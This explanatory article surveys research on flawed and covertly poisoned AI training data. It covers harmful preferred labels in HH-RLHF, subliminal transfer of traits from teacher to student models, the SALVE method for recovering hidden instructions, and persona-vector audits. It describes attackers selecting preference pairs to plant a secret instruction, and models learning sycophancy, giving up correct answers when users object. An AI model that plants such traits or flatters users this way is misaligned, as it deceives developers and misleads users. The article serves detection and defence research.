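| Harmful: complies with the request or expresses harmful opinions | 43.7% |

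Most of these labels could still be correct, and so pass a label audit, because a harmful response can be less harmful than the alternative. But a developer who treats the preferred responses as examples of good behaviour would be training on harmful answers more than 40% of the time.

Movva and colleagues' method can't easily find pairs in which both responses are harmful. If both explain how to steal a car, subtracting one response's embedding from the other's removes most of what they share, including the harm. The remaining difference might be that one explanation is shorter. A person who reads both responses notices immediately that neither is acceptable.

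But someone who reads a few hundred pairs would struggle to detect that expressing uncertainty lowers the win rate by 14 points. If 23 of every hundred pairs contain one response that expresses more uncertainty than the other, the more uncertain response would still win in about ten of those 23.

People can agree quite well on what a response contains, even if they disagree about which response is better. For *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers labelled 6,501 preferences from HH-RLHF with the human values each preference expressed. On 200 items that all five labelled, they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. They had worked through examples together beforehand, which probably helped.

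Programs can search HH-RLHF for human choices that contradict each other. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) measured how a language model's confidence in a human choice changed after the model was shown a similar prompt with its label. A sharp drop suggests that the two labels follow different rules. They also flagged choices in which the model had very low confidence from the start. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged each flagged pair alongside its most contradictory neighbour.

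Gemini classified 32.4% of about 8,500 flagged pairs as faulty, compared with 14.9% of randomly chosen pairs. If the random rate holds for all 160,800 training pairs, about 24,000 are faulty, and the flagged pairs include only about 2,750 of them, a recall of roughly 11%.

These counts depend heavily on which language model judges the errors, and no person checked them. Gemini confirmed 191 errors in the test set. At least one of two other language models agreed on 118 of them, and both agreed on 38. Repairing the training data raised a model's accuracy on the original test labels only from 68.5% to 69.0%.

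*RLTHF* (2025) describes a blunter approach, in which researchers trained a reward model on HH-RLHF's own labels and then reversed the 25% that conflicted with its predictions. A chatbot trained on the altered labels beat an earlier version of itself 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the original labels. The researchers take this as evidence that the reversal corrected more labels than it damaged. The reversal could also have helped by making the labels more consistent, since it replaced unusual choices with typical ones.

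### Traits in data that looks harmless

In all these examples, a reader who knew what to look for could see the pattern. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a more troubling case in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the experiment and repeated part of it:

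1. Give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
2. Ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
3. Remove any answer that contains something other than numbers.
4. Train a "student", a copy of the original model, on the remaining sequences.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favourite animal far more frequently than a student trained on numbers from an ordinary model. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the training data was computer code or written reasoning, and when the teacher's trait was a harmful tendency.

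Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect for animals and extended it to politicians. One version of the small model Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers after training on ordinary numbers, and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him. They also trained a simple program to distinguish ordinary numbers from those of a teacher that favoured pandas. Its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

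Traits can also pass through ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (2026), a teacher paraphrased text while keeping its meaning, and strict filters removed any reference to the trait. Two of five traits still passed strongly to the student. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student wrote its own answers and a judge with the trait only scored them. The trait still reached the student in 17 of 48 experimental designs.

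Testing the student for the teacher's exact trait can miss part of the effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training often made related traits more likely too.

### Replications that failed

The effect is unreliable, though. In van der Weijden and colleagues' tests, Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teacher models that favored those animals. Training on chess moves also transferred traits less strongly than training on numbers.

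Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning comes from LoRA, a common training shortcut that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The addition's "rank" determines how complex the change can be. They found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Like earlier researchers, they saw no effect in Llama 3.1.

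The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question. Qwen was trained with its default system prompt on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. It then mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in at most 13% when tested with no system prompt, not far above the original 9%. When both training and testing used a ChatGPT system prompt instead, the figure reached 98%. A safety test that uses a different system prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss the trait.

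But a student's failure to learn a trait doesn't prove that the data is clean. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) recovered traits from datasets that had no visible effect on the student. When they changed how the student trained, some models that had shown no subliminal learning began to show it. LoRA settings may therefore determine whether a student picks up a signal that is already in the data.

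*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tested what happens when each student model becomes the next teacher. If the trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly over later generations.

### Recovering the hidden instruction

Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, looks for the instruction that best explains a dataset. Suppose an unknown instruction s* produced the numbers. For any other instruction s, the model's average loss on them is

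loss(s) = constant + KL(answers under s* ‖ answers under s)

The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so on average no instruction can fit the data better than the real one.

Nobody can try every possible instruction, so SALVE first finds a list of numbers that, used in place of a written instruction, makes the data as probable as possible. The model then puts those numbers into words, one sentence at a time, and SALVE keeps the versions that best predict the data.

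In tests on teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. The best earlier method was right in 7 attempts, and seven others were never right. One of those seven used GPT-5.4 mini to propose instructions based on examples from the dataset. One proposed instruction was to be a strict solver of number puzzles, and a human reader would probably have reached the same conclusion.

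SALVE also worked on real preference data. An attacker can select pairs from an existing dataset that agree with a secret instruction, without altering any of them. Each pair would pass an individual review, but SALVE reliably detected the instruction behind the selection. All of these tests used planted traits, and the main test used the model that had produced the numbers. An auditor may not have that model.

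### Scoring items by the shift they would cause

In 2025, Anthropic researchers proposed a different kind of check, based on persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. To find it, researchers average the model's activity over responses that show the trait and subtract the average over responses that don't.

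They score a training item by measuring how far its response lies along this direction and subtracting the same measurement for the response the model would have written itself. If the training response measures 3 and the model's own measures 1, the item's score of 2 suggests that training on it will make the model more sycophantic. In principle, this score could be used to find items that look harmless to a person or language model reading the text.

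Other research also suggests that such directions matter. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from early in training still changed the finished model's behaviour as expected. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that removing the direction associated with the teacher's trait from the training data prevented subliminal learning.

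Filtering individual items can still fail if each carries only a trace of the problem. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, a model with public training data. They asked it factual questions and, when it answered correctly, objected as the user. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

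The preference data contained little sign of this. Only 4% of it was conversations with more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 conversations. None of those showed the model giving in to a false objection.

Blank and colleagues then used a probe to look for the items responsible. Much like a persona vector, a probe measures a trait from a model's internal activity. Removing up to 60,000 items found this way had little effect on sycophancy, although the same method had worked for other kinds of behaviour.

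They traced much of the increase to the models that wrote the responses. In about half of the data, the preferred response always came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one in the same test. Training on this half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and reversing every label in it reduced the rate to 0.6%.

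Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the student's sycophancy rate. A developer could therefore have predicted the problem by testing both models before they wrote any responses, but reading the responses would have revealed almost nothing.
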